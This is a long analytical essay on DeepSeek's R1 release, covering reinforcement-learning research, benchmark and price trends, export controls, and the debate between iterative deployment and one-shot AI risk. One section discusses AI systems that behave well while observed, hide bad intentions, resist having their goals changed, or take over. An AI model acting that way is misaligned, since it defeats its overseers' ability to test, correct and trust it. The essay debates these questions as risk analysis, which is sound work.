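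Yue and colleagues did not compare R1-Zero with V3's base model, and most of the models they tested were trained on a much smaller scale than R1-Zero. They left open whether more training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. DeepSeek's conclusion is close to theirs in one respect, since it says base models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning".

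For most users, the distinction matters less than it sounds. Someone who asks a question once and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one gains a new capability when the model goes from being right 2% of the time to 90%. The distinction matters more to anyone who can check answers automatically, because they may be able to get much of the same capability from the base model by trying many times.

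Later work suggests that both sides were partly right. The main weakness of earlier studies was that nobody knew what the base models had already learned. To avoid this problem, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained their own small models (100 million parameters) on artificial arithmetic problems needing two to ten operations. They then applied GRPO to problems of different difficulty and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

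On problems with up to ten operations, reinforcement learning improved the score on the first attempt but not at 128 attempts, as the earlier study had found. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised the score at 128 attempts by up to 42 points and enabled the models to solve harder problems that they previously couldn't solve even with 128 attempts. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations brought little benefit, because the models almost never earned a reward.

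The base model also needed some earlier training on the setting of a problem. Reinforcement learning carried its skills over to another setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, when 1% of its original training text used that setting, but not when 0.1% or none of it did.

On this account, reinforcement learning adds abilities when the questions are just beyond what the model can reliably do, and otherwise mostly improves reliability. The experiment is well controlled, but its model is very different from R1, which has almost 7,000 times as many parameters and learned from ordinary text. The result does suggest a practical method of training, in which the questions get harder as the model improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes up this idea and argues that training in a planned sequence can give a model abilities that its base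 model lacks.

### How quickly the copies appeared

Anyone with a large enough server could have an exact copy of R1 on 20 January. The table shows how long other kinds of copy took.

| Days after release | What appeared | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Bespoke-Stratos, trained on R1's outputs | 7B and 32B |
| 4 | TinyZero, using the method on number puzzles | 3B |
| 5 | HKUST's model, using the method on mathematics | 7B |
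| 7 | Unsloth's compressed R1 | 671B |
| 21 | DeepScaleR, built on a distilled model | 1.5B |
| 56 | DAPO, ahead of DeepSeek's own run at the same size | 32B |
| 126 | Open-R1's match for a distilled model | 7B |

Outsiders had the basic method working on a small model within four days, but needed eight weeks to match DeepSeek's results with a 32-billion-parameter model. That model was about a twentieth of R1's size and was trained only on mathematics. None of these projects repeated the method on a model as large as V3, let alone all four stages of R1's training.

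The first few days also make reproducing an unfamiliar technique look faster than it is. The teams had capable base models and a published algorithm, and those who finished within a week had probably been running similar experiments already. R1's outputs spread faster than its method because using them required only a list of questions, a few hundred dollars and ordinary training software.

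## Whether R1 was a jump in capability or a step on a trend

People who disagreed about whether R1 was a breakthrough were often judging it by different measures. R1 scored much higher than any earlier model with open weights, but no higher than the best public model. The price of performance close to o1's also fell abruptly, largely because OpenAI had charged so much for o1, and public awareness changed faster than either scores or prices.

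### The best score of any public model

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. R1 scores 139.7, and OpenAI's o1, released 46 days before R1, scores 142.7. The two models' 90% confidence intervals do not quite overlap, so o1 was probably better overall, although R1 matched it in mathematics. R1 was probably better than OpenAI's earlier o1-preview, which scores 135.8 and came out 130 days before R1.

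DeepSeek's own comparison gives a similar picture. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, o1 scored higher than R1 on 6 of the 11 benchmarks with scores for both models. Epoch AI suspects that o1's true lead was a little larger, because developers tend to publish comparisons that flatter their own models.

The bigger jump at the frontier had come in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini. The smaller model scored 136.6, up from a previous best of 130.0. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. R1 was slightly below the faster trend, which had reached the same score in mid-November 2024, two months before R1's release.

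OpenAI had also announced a stronger model, o3, on 20 December. It scores 147.1, but the public could not use it until April 2025. R1 was further behind o3 than it was behind the best model the public could use in January.

### The best score of any open-weight model

For people who needed open weights, R1 was a jump in capability. The best open-weight model on the index had been V3, at 133.1. R1, released 25 days after V3, scored 6.6 points higher, about as much as the frontier gains in six months. The gap between the best open and closed models shrank from about 9.5 points to 3.

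V3 is not a reasoning model, so Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview is a fairer comparison for R1. It has no score on the index, but DeepSeek reported that it scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, or 15 of the 30 problems. R1 averaged about 24. The table adds other models from the same months, with scores that their developers published under somewhat different conditions.

| Date | Model | Weights | AIME 2024, % | Epoch's index |
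| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview | Closed | 44.6 | 135.8 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek R1-Lite-Preview | Not published | 52.5 | No score |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba QwQ-32B-Preview | Open | 50.0 | No score |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | Closed | 79.2 | 142.7 |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | Open | 39.2 | 133.1 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Open | 79.8 | 139.7 |
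| 20 January 2025 | Moonshot Kimi k1.5 | Not published | 77.5 | No score |
| 21 January 2025 | Google Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (updated) | Closed | 73.3 | 136.2 |
| 31 January 2025 | OpenAI o3-mini | Closed | 87.3 (highest setting) | 141.5 |

If DeepSeek had published the weights of R1-Lite-Preview in November, the jump would have been only slightly smaller, because that model was barely better at mathematics than QwQ. OpenAI's customers had seen a similar jump on this test in under three months, from 44.6% with o1-preview to 79.2% with o1.

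### The price of a given score

DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, and OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. The ratio for input tokens was about the same ($0.55 against $15).

The price of an answer also depends on how much the model writes. R1 averaged 8,793 tokens on competition problems, which cost about 2 cents at DeepSeek's price and would have cost 53 cents at OpenAI's price for o1. If o1 needed only half as many tokens, its answers would cost about 14 times as much as R1's, rather than 27 times. Epoch AI thought R1 might write less than o1, which would widen the gap, but was unsure.

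A 27-fold difference could still be part of a trend, because AI prices had been falling very quickly. If a price falls by a factor F in d days, the equivalent yearly factor is

$$F^{365/d}$$

o1-preview also cost $60, so R1 offered better performance for a 27th of the price 130 days later. That is equivalent to about 11,000-fold a year. Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching various benchmark scores had fallen, and found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The price of GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. By this comparison, R1 was far ahead of the trend.

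But o1-mini had always offered o1-preview's level of performance for less money. It scored slightly higher on Epoch's index and cost $12, according to Interconnects, which described R1's price advantage over it as "almost a 10x difference". The correct ratio is 5.5, equivalent to about 120-fold a year, which is well within Epoch AI's range.

Other estimates show costs falling more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one based on the expected cost of a correct answer, which rises when a model writes more or fails more often. By that measure, costs fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 but only 3.2-fold on AIME 2024. At the AIME rate, R1 would look ahead of the trend even with o1-mini as the starting point.

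The price of performance near the full o1's level did fall suddenly, but R1 wasn't the only cheap model about to be released. Eleven days after R1, OpenAI released o3-mini, which scores higher than R1 on the index, at $4.40 per million output tokens, about a fourteenth of o1's price. OpenAI was developing o3-mini before R1 came out, though R1 may have influenced its price.

Epoch AI attributed most of the price gap between R1 and o1 to OpenAI's large profit margins and DeepSeek's very small ones. Interconnects also wrote that OpenAI had been able to charge more because it had no competitors, and predicted a price war. If they are right, competition made the price fall abruptly while the cost of running such models was falling more steadily.

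### Public awareness

Awareness is harder to measure than price, but it seems to have risen suddenly in the last week of January. Estimated app downloads roughly tripled within days, and by 31 January DeepSeek's daily traffic was well above that of Claude, Perplexity and Gemini, according to SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis added that DeepSeek was not really news to people who followed the industry closely, and that it had been discussing the company for months.

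Some of those people had already been surprised in November. On the day DeepSeek announced R1-Lite-Preview, a LessWrong user posted *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* (2024). The user had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind the frontier and wrote, "now I don't know what to think".

One reply argued that nothing surprising had happened. People usually put Chinese laboratories six months to a year behind, and according to press reports OpenAI had invented the method behind o1 in the summer of 2023. DeepSeek was claiming to match o1-preview, which was more than two months old and much weaker than the full o1. Catching up is also easier once someone has shown that an idea works. The commenter recommended comparing each new Chinese model with the best Western model from six to twelve months earlier, because people tend to forget how much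 time has passed.

Another user tested the preview and found it level with o1-preview on high-school competition mathematics, but worse than the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story. Someone else asked why Google and Anthropic had not released reasoning models if DeepSeek could, and Google released one 29 days later. When V3 came out in December, the thread also included its reported training cost of $5.6 million, a month before newspapers blamed that figure for the fall in Nvidia's shares.

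The forum's readers were therefore adjusting their expectations two months before the public did.

### What spring 2025 would have looked like without R1

Several developers were close to R1's level in January. Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1 and claimed it matched o1. Moonshot's paper described a similar training method, which rewarded correct answers without scoring each step of the reasoning. Google had released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in December and updated it the day after R1 came out. People could use it for free and read its reasoning.

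Without R1, people using hosted services would probably have had equally capable models by spring. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and OpenAI released o3 in April. All three score higher than R1 on Epoch's index. OpenAI might have released o3-mini slightly later, if it did bring that release forward in response to R1.

Without R1, an open-weights model that matched it would probably have taken longer to appear. Alibaba released the finished QwQ-32B on 6 March, 45 days after R1, and reported 79.5% on AIME 2024, almost the same as R1's score. Its larger Qwen3 followed on 28 April, 98 days after R1, and scores 139.6 on the index, level with R1.

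Those intervals may underestimate R1's effect, because Alibaba could read DeepSeek's paper and study its model before releasing either of its own. But Alibaba had already published an open reasoning model in November, and Moonshot's paper would have made a similar recipe public anyway. Without R1, a delay of a few months seems more likely than one of years. There is less reason to think another release would have attracted as much attention, since Moonshot's and Google's releases that January attracted far less.

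### Amodei's case that DeepSeek was on trend

Nine days after R1's release, Anthropic's chief executive made the best-known case that DeepSeek's models were roughly what people should have expected. Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, started from three claims about how AI develops:

- Spending more on training makes models better in a fairly predictable way. As an illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks and a $10 million one 40%.
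- New ideas and better hardware keep lowering the cost of any given level of performance. Amodei guessed that this cost was falling about fourfold a year. Companies spend the savings on training better models, so their budgets don't shrink.
- Occasionally developers find a new kind of training to scale up. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains.

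Amodei considered V3 more innovative than R1. He estimated that training costs fall about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should cost a quarter to a third as much to train about a year later. He thought V3 was worse than Sonnet by an amount equivalent to another halving of training cost, so V3 would be on trend even at about an eighth of Sonnet's cost.

Amodei said that Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If it cost $45 million or less, V3 fits his trend, because an eighth of $45 million is about $5.6 million, the reported cost of V3.

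The weak point in Amodei's argument is the fourfold rate. In 2020 his team estimated a rate of 1.68-fold a year, excluding hardware improvements, though he thought progress had since accelerated. At the old rate, V3 should have cost a bit less than a third as much as Sonnet, so it would have been ahead of the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $19 million. Amodei was probably right that the old rate was too low, but readers had to take the new one largely on trust from the head of a rival company.

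Epoch AI's price data offer some independent support. In June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $6 per million tokens and scored 56% on GPQA Diamond. The price of a model scoring at least that high fell to $2.19 in September (from Google), $0.48 in December (DeepSeek's V3), and $0.18 in February 2025 (Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash). V3 was one step in a rapid decline, and Google undercut it within six weeks. But these are prices charged to customers, so they are only indirect evidence about training costs.

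Amodei said that R1 itself "essentially replicates" o1. He thought that adding reasoning to V3 had probably been very cheap, and DeepSeek confirmed this when it later put the cost at $294,000. He described a "crossover point" at which several companies with a strong base model could produce a good reasoning model, because reinforcement learning for reasoning was at such an early stage. Kimi k1.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking support this explanation.

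He expected the crossover to end quickly as companies spent more, which has proved only partly right. By the end of 2025, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai had all released open reasoning models that score higher than o1, so good reasoning models were not limited to a few rich companies. The best ones still came from the United States.

In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one commenter objected that Amodei had neglected R1-Zero. The team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark considered R1-Zero much more important than R1 because it learned to reason without worked examples. The commenter asked whether the big laboratories already knew this could work. If they did, R1-Zero would not have surprised Amodei, but it was still a discovery for everyone outside those laboratories.

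### The argument over chip exports

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Many people took DeepSeek's success as a sign that the policy had failed, but Amodei argued that this success made the controls more important.

Amodei's argument depends on companies reinvesting their savings, in which case the country with more chips stays ahead. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and arrive in 2026 or 2027. Whether China also had such AI would then depend on how well export controls were enforced.

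DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei did not think this revealed a serious failure of US export controls. Some of the chips were probably smuggled, but DeepSeek seemed to have bought others before the US banned them, and others were still legal. He argued that smugglers might be able to hide $1 billion worth of chips but would struggle to hide $100 billion worth.

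If R1 was unexceptional, that helps Amodei's case for tighter US restrictions, because a real break in the trend might have made large numbers of chips unnecessary. *Anthropic CEO* (2025), an article on Hugging Face, summarised his message as saying that R1 was good but not exceptional, and that the US should tighten restrictions just in case. This summary makes his position sound odder than it is.

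The strongest reply was that the controls had pushed DeepSeek to become efficient. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published on the same day as Amodei's essay, argued that the restrictions might be speeding up China's progress by making its engineers do more with less. It added that overly broad controls cost American companies sales. Amodei denied that scarcity was the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations, because he thought DeepSeek had only two to three times fewer chips than the major American laboratories. Both explanations could be partly true. A company with unlimited chips would have had less reason to pursue efficiency, but many companies are short of chips and few of them have produced a model like V3.

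Others defended the controls but expected less of them. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) called for smarter controls. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argued that the US would have to stop large-scale smuggling and prevent the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC from building a competitive alternative to Nvidia's chips. According to the paper, both would be extremely difficult, and controls could at best slow China.

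Later developments fit this more modest view fairly well. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier. Export controls explain only part of the difference in spending, since American companies also have far more money.

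### How far behind open and Chinese models are now

*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on LessWrong, finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release and has grown since. If R1 had started a new trend, the gap should have kept shrinking.

For each of 17 benchmarks, the analysis sets a series of target scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measures how long open models took to reach a target after a closed model first did. R1 reached several targets 4.3 months after o1-preview first reached them. In 2026, the lag is four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions.

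Developers of open models may have trained more heavily on material resembling the public tests, which would make private tests a better guide. But researchers often run open models through outside providers to keep private questions secret, and a faulty setup can lower scores. Some of the older scores also come from the developers themselves.

The table compares these results with other estimates.

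| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, overall index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, overall index | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, overall index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models, public tests | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
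| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models, private tests | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| UK's AI Security Institute | Open and closed models, cyber capabilities | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, furniture-assembly test | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The definition of catching up accounts for some of the variation. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model had to score higher, the four-month lag would become six. The average lag for Chinese models, from Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries, is longer than the average for open models partly because Meta's Llama models often led the open group before 2025. The two cyber estimates, from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models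 are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, are reasonably close.

USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report from the US congressional commission on China, says the gap between the two countries narrowed dramatically in 2025. This is consistent with the lag having grown since R1, because R1 came out in January of that year and accounted for much of the narrowing. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model on Epoch's index in mid-August 2026, scores 157.3. The frontier trend had reached that score about five months before K3's release, whereas it had reached R1's score two months before R1's release.

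## Whether one release can be evidence about gradual or sudden exposure

R1 was a large advance for people who needed open weights but a small one for people who already paid for o1, so both sides of an older argument about gradual exposure can cite it. Since 2023, OpenAI has argued for iterative deployment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people must handle the first dangerous system correctly on the first try, and that practice on weaker systems may not prepare them for it.

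### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues for a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. A gradual transition would give people and governments time to understand what is happening, try the systems themselves, adapt the economy and write regulations. It would also let them work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI thought that planning everything beforehand would not work, because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It therefore wanted to learn by deploying weaker systems first, so that society would face as few "one shot to get it right" situations as possible.

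OpenAI said it would significantly change the policy if deployment began to do more harm than good, for example by helping malicious actors or accelerating an unsafe race. It also expected that developers might need to agree to slow down at critical moments.

OpenAI restated the case in 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It said it had initially withheld the language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it then expected AGI to arrive at a single discontinuous moment. It now saw the first AGI as one in a series of increasingly useful systems, with developers learning from each system how to make the next one safe. It intended to study reasoning models through real-world use.

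Two of OpenAI's caveats apply to R1. OpenAI called lessons from earlier models and other training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It also wrote that anyone sharing the weights of increasingly capable models should consider how a malicious person could modify them.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the new account pushed OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. GPT-2 is an odd example of the old approach, because OpenAI released it in stages over 2019, which looks a lot like iterative deployment.

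In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objected that OpenAI's plan rested on unproven assumptions. MIRI also found OpenAI's message about the pace of development confusing and asked what "continuous" meant. The question matters because a capability that doubles every week grows continuously but gives people hardly any time to learn from each step.

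### The case that practice may not be enough

Yudkowsky was pessimistic long before R1. In an April 2022 post, he declared it obvious that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

The book divides the future into two periods. In the first, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist when people change its goals. In the second, it could do both if it tried. Developers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second.

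Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difficulty with an analogy in the book's online supplement, which a participant reproduced in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. Suppose you want to know whether your co-worker Bob would be a good dictator, so you make him mock dictator of a small town. He behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so the test can't show what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to read an AI's mind or stage a convincing opportunity for it to take over, but they would be relying on an untested theory of how its mind works and how it changes as the AI becomes more capable.

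An alignment researcher in the same discussion found this scenario unlikely. He argued that the world will see many generations of Bobs, each with a little more responsibility than the last, and that Bobs with bad intentions would at some point fail to hide them. Developers would see larger and larger failures and could learn from each one. Others replied that developers already see such failures and only patch them, and that if an AI able to take over passes every earlier test, nobody can rerun the last one.

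Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, tried to clarify what he means by having only one try. One of his examples is Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost contact with in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve and collected for eleven months in zero gravity, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's experience with earlier probes, excellent physics and vacuum chambers on Earth all helped, but none of them reproduced eleven months of weightless flight.

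Yudkowsky therefore agrees that people can learn from weaker systems, and the disagreement is about whether they can learn enough. In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, a commenter quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects experiments and trial and error to teach a lot. Another commenter called this a quantitative disagreement about how much of what people learn from weaker systems carries over to stronger ones, and thought that one could not estimate this for AI from Yudkowsky's historical analogies. That seems right, and R1 would have to help with that estimate to be evidence about gradual or sudden exposure.

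### Did society absorb the shock?

Someone who favours iterative deployment can point to how quickly things settled down after January 2025. Italy's regulator blocked the service within ten days of the release, and ChatGPT's free users had a reasoning model within eleven. In early March, Tech Brew's *Why DeepSeek hasn't slowed Nvidia's roll* (2025) reported that demand for Nvidia's chips remained strong and that the other big technology companies had come through earnings season largely unscathed. Analysts thought the market had overreacted. On this reading, the abrupt release alarmed people and taught them something useful, but did little lasting damage.

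An obvious objection is that there was not much to absorb. R1 was good at mathematics and programming contests, but it lacked the abilities the dispute is about, since it could not take over anything or stop its developers from retraining it. Investors' recovery from a one-day fall in share prices is weak evidence that governments could cope with a model that helped people build weapons.

The argument also creates a problem for supporters of OpenAI's claim that gradual exposure is better than sudden exposure. If society coped well with a sudden release, gradual releases may be less important than OpenAI thinks. A supporter could answer that people coped because o1 had prepared them, but the investors who sold on 27 January do not seem to have been prepared.

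Speed also means little without something to compare it to, since three weeks is fast for a privacy investigation but could be far too slow for a cyberattack. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay recast the problem as one of control, in which a system fails if it goes off course faster than anyone can correct it. R1 provides some evidence about the speed of correction, which took the quickest companies and regulators between one and three weeks, but almost none about how fast a dangerous model would go wrong.

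### Did one company set the pace for everyone?

A critic of iterative deployment can instead point out that no American company or government had any say in when DeepSeek gave the public a free model close to o1 in capability. OpenAI's policy assumes that a developer decides how large each step is and can slow down if the risks grow.

Rivals then changed their release plans, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment* (2025) that R1 forced them to. DeepSeek also could not take the model back, although according to DeepSeek (2026), in July 2026 it retired "deepseek-reasoner", the API name under which it had launched R1.

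The release also interrupted the process on which OpenAI's argument depends, in which lessons from one model make the next one safer. OpenAI can apply those lessons to its own models, but competitors do not have to. DeepSeek published R1 without the safeguards of its hosted service and without an assessment of how people might modify the model.

The best reply is that DeepSeek was following OpenAI. R1's release spread an existing capability faster, but there is little sign that it advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. If the danger comes from the first system of a new kind, the company that builds that system still decides when to release it.

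The critic's argument also does not address Yudkowsky and Soares's main claim. They would expect trouble even if one careful company controlled every release, because that company would still have to get from Before to After. R1 belongs to Before, as does any release whose failures people survive to study. Such a release can show whether lessons from one fairly harmless model apply to the next, but not whether they will still apply in the move from Before to After.

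OpenAI has moved somewhat closer to its critics' position on the pace of AI development. Its later statement *Built for broad benefit* calls for an organisation that would enable the world to act together, including by slowing frontier development when safety needs time to catch up. One company releasing its own models gradually would not enable such joint action.

### How far one case should move an opinion

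Evidence favours a hypothesis if it was more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternative. The likelihood ratio measures by how much. For hypotheses A and B and evidence E,

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before seeing the evidence, and the second is the likelihood ratio.

Here is an invented example. Let A be the hypothesis that lessons from weaker models carry over well enough to make dangerous ones safe, and B the hypothesis that they don't. Suppose markets and the public settle down within two months of an abrupt release, and the probability of this is 0.8 under A and 0.5 under B. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6. Someone who started with even odds should now give A odds of 1.6 to 1, or a probability of about 62%. Someone who started at 20% should move to 29%,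 and someone at 90% to 94%.

A person would need seven such results in a row to get from even odds to 95%. Even if A were true, one release in five would turn out badly, and each bad result would cancel about two good ones, so reaching 95% would take about 15 releases on average. This assumes that the releases are independent, but releases by the same company, seen by the same investors, are not.

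The invented numbers also overstate R1's value as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares never predicted that a model of R1's ability would cause a catastrophe, so they could expect society to settle down almost as confidently as OpenAI would. If OpenAI's probability were 0.8 and theirs were 0.78, the evidence would raise a 50% credence in OpenAI's view to just under 51%. I suspect most of the confident claims about what R1 proved come from people who ask whether the event fits their own view but forget to ask whether it fits the other one equally well.

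R1 is much better evidence for the narrower claim that one company can make public what its rivals have chosen to keep private. One example is enough to show that this can happen, but it would take many more to show how often it does or whether it usually ends well.

### The effect of choosing a dramatic case

People discuss R1 because of what happened on 27 January, and that changes what they can learn from it. In another invented example, either 5% or 15% of major AI releases cause a public shock, and the two rates start out equally likely. If someone picks a release at random and finds that it caused a shock, the likelihood ratio is 3 in favour of the 15% rate, which raises the probability of that rate from 50% to 75%.

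Suppose that person looks through 20 releases and picks the most dramatic. The chance that at least one of the 20 caused a shock is 96% at the higher rate and 64% at the lower one. The ratio falls to 1.5, so the probability of the higher rate rises only from 50% to 60%. If the person instead counts all 20 and finds exactly one shock, the evidence favors the lower rate. That result has a probability of 14% at the higher rate and 38% at the lower, so the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 27%. Studying only the most dramatic release leaves out the quiet ones, which contain most of the information.

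DeepSeek's news page lists 16 new or updated models between September 2024 and October 2026. Only R1 preceded a worldwide fall in technology shares.

Selection also weakens the claim that society recovered quickly, because the weeks after a record one-day loss will nearly always look calmer, whether or not anyone has adapted.

### Five other releases

The table compares R1 with four other DeepSeek releases and with ChatGPT.

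| Release | What was new | Channels | Warning | Reaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | A free chat interface to a type of model already in OpenAI's API | Website | None | Enormous public interest; no sudden market fall |
| V3, 26 December 2024 | A strong general model with a very low reported training cost | Weights, website, API | Weights a day early, without documentation | Mostly among specialists; Nvidia at a record high 11 days later |
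| R1, 20 January 2025 | Reasoning near o1's level with open weights | Weights, app, website, API | A preview of a smaller model two months earlier | First place in the US App Store; Nvidia down 17% a week later |
| R1-0528, 28 May 2025 | Better reasoning and programming | Weights, app, website, API | Weights a few hours before the announcement | Little press coverage; Nvidia up about 4% |
| V4 Preview, 24 April 2026 | A much larger model that handles very long texts | Weights, website, API | Months of public anticipation | Subdued, mainly affecting other Chinese companies' shares |
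| V4-Pro general release, 13 August 2026 | Better performance as an agent | App, website, API | Six weeks' notice of a July date, which it missed | No market shock comparable to R1's |

ChatGPT is the clearest case of the public encountering a capability long after it was developed. Developers had been able to use similar models through OpenAI's API, but few other people had. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. OpenAI later called the launch a Rorschach test for the field, because people who expected continuous progress saw it as a chance to learn, while those who expected a sudden leap saw it as a setback for safety. Reactions to R1 have likewise depended largely on what people already expected.

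R1-0528, the May 2025 update to R1, is an especially useful comparison because DeepSeek used nearly all the same channels. *DeepSeek Unveils Major Upgrade to Match Rivals Like ChatGPT* (Liu and Jia, 2025) reports that the company uploaded the weights on a Wednesday morning and announced them only later that day. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1-0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3* described the model as nearly equal to the best paid models. Mowshowitz searched the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal and found no articles about the update.

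He quotes the writer Gwern, who thought Nvidia's 4% rise refuted the idea that R1 alone had caused January's crash. The rise is weak evidence against that idea, because Nvidia published its quarterly results on the day R1-0528 came out, and good results more likely explain the rise. The update was also a much smaller step than the original R1. In Epoch AI's tests, it scored 76% on graduate-level science questions, against 72% for the original, and remained well behind o3 on competition mathematics.

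The V4 preview was a larger step. Its Pro version had 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as R1. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the release that the biggest effects so far were on the shares of other Chinese companies. Deccan Herald's *DeepSeek's new AI model does not wow markets in fast-changing industry* reported that stock markets in South Korea and Taiwan reached new highs the following Monday on optimism about AI. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that investors now expected new competitors and had already allowed for them in share prices.

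DeepSeek formally announced the general release of V4 in advance, and TechNode's *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid-July with new peak-time API pricing* (2026) reported the plan on 30 June. DeepSeek released V4-Pro on 13 August and introduced off-peak API prices at half the peak rate (DeepSeek, 2026). By then the company was trying to regain ground from Chinese rivals, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026).

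### Abruptness, surprise or price

How suddenly a model was released is a poor predictor of the reaction to it. DeepSeek gave less warning of R1-0528 than of R1, whose preview had been online for two months, yet the update drew little reaction. DeepSeek also gave almost no warning of V3. The link holds better for ChatGPT, which came without warning and drew a huge public response, but it did not frighten investors.

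Price is not a much better explanation, since investors ignored V3's low training cost for a month. V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, reached general release about two weeks before V4-Pro and was extremely cheap. *DeepSeek V4 Flash hailed as 'Ferrari at bicycle prices'* (Shen, 2026) quotes a user who spent $0.31 on a day of difficult tasks, after paying $35 for similar work with Kimi K3 and other models at that price. The article, published in a Chinese state-run newspaper, is a collection of enthusiastic posts, so it is poor evidence of typical opinion. But it does show that a very low price could excite developers without causing a reaction like the one in January 2025.

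Surprise best explains why the reactions in January 2025 and April 2026 differed. In January 2025 a little-known Chinese company nearly matched OpenAI at a time when American technology shares were expensive and investors expected a few firms to dominate. By April 2026 DeepSeek was well known and cheap Chinese models were normal. Price probably still mattered, because it was part of what surprised people in 2025.

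This explanation is somewhat circular, though, because analysts inferred the surprise from the reaction it is meant to explain. V4 also led its Chinese rivals by less than R1 had, and a smaller lead might cause less excitement even among people who never expected the model. With only six releases to compare, five of them from one company, several explanations fit.

The problem is worse because DeepSeek released R1 with three features at once, which were its weights, visible traces and a free app. Each can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations, and R1 is an example of only one. Among the others, R1-Lite-Preview had traces and free web access without released weights, and V3 had released weights without traces. Neither caused a comparable shock, but both were weaker than R1, so the missing feature may not be the reason. R1-0528 had all three features and still caused no shock,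 so the combination was not enough to cause one.

The features may also have worked only in combination. Perhaps people noticed R1 because of the app and decided it was good after reading the traces, while investors concluded from the weights that OpenAI could not keep charging so much. In that case, the reaction can't be divided into shares caused by each feature. Mowshowitz also cites timing as a factor, since DeepSeek released R1 shortly before several American models that would have made it look less impressive.

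### What data would help

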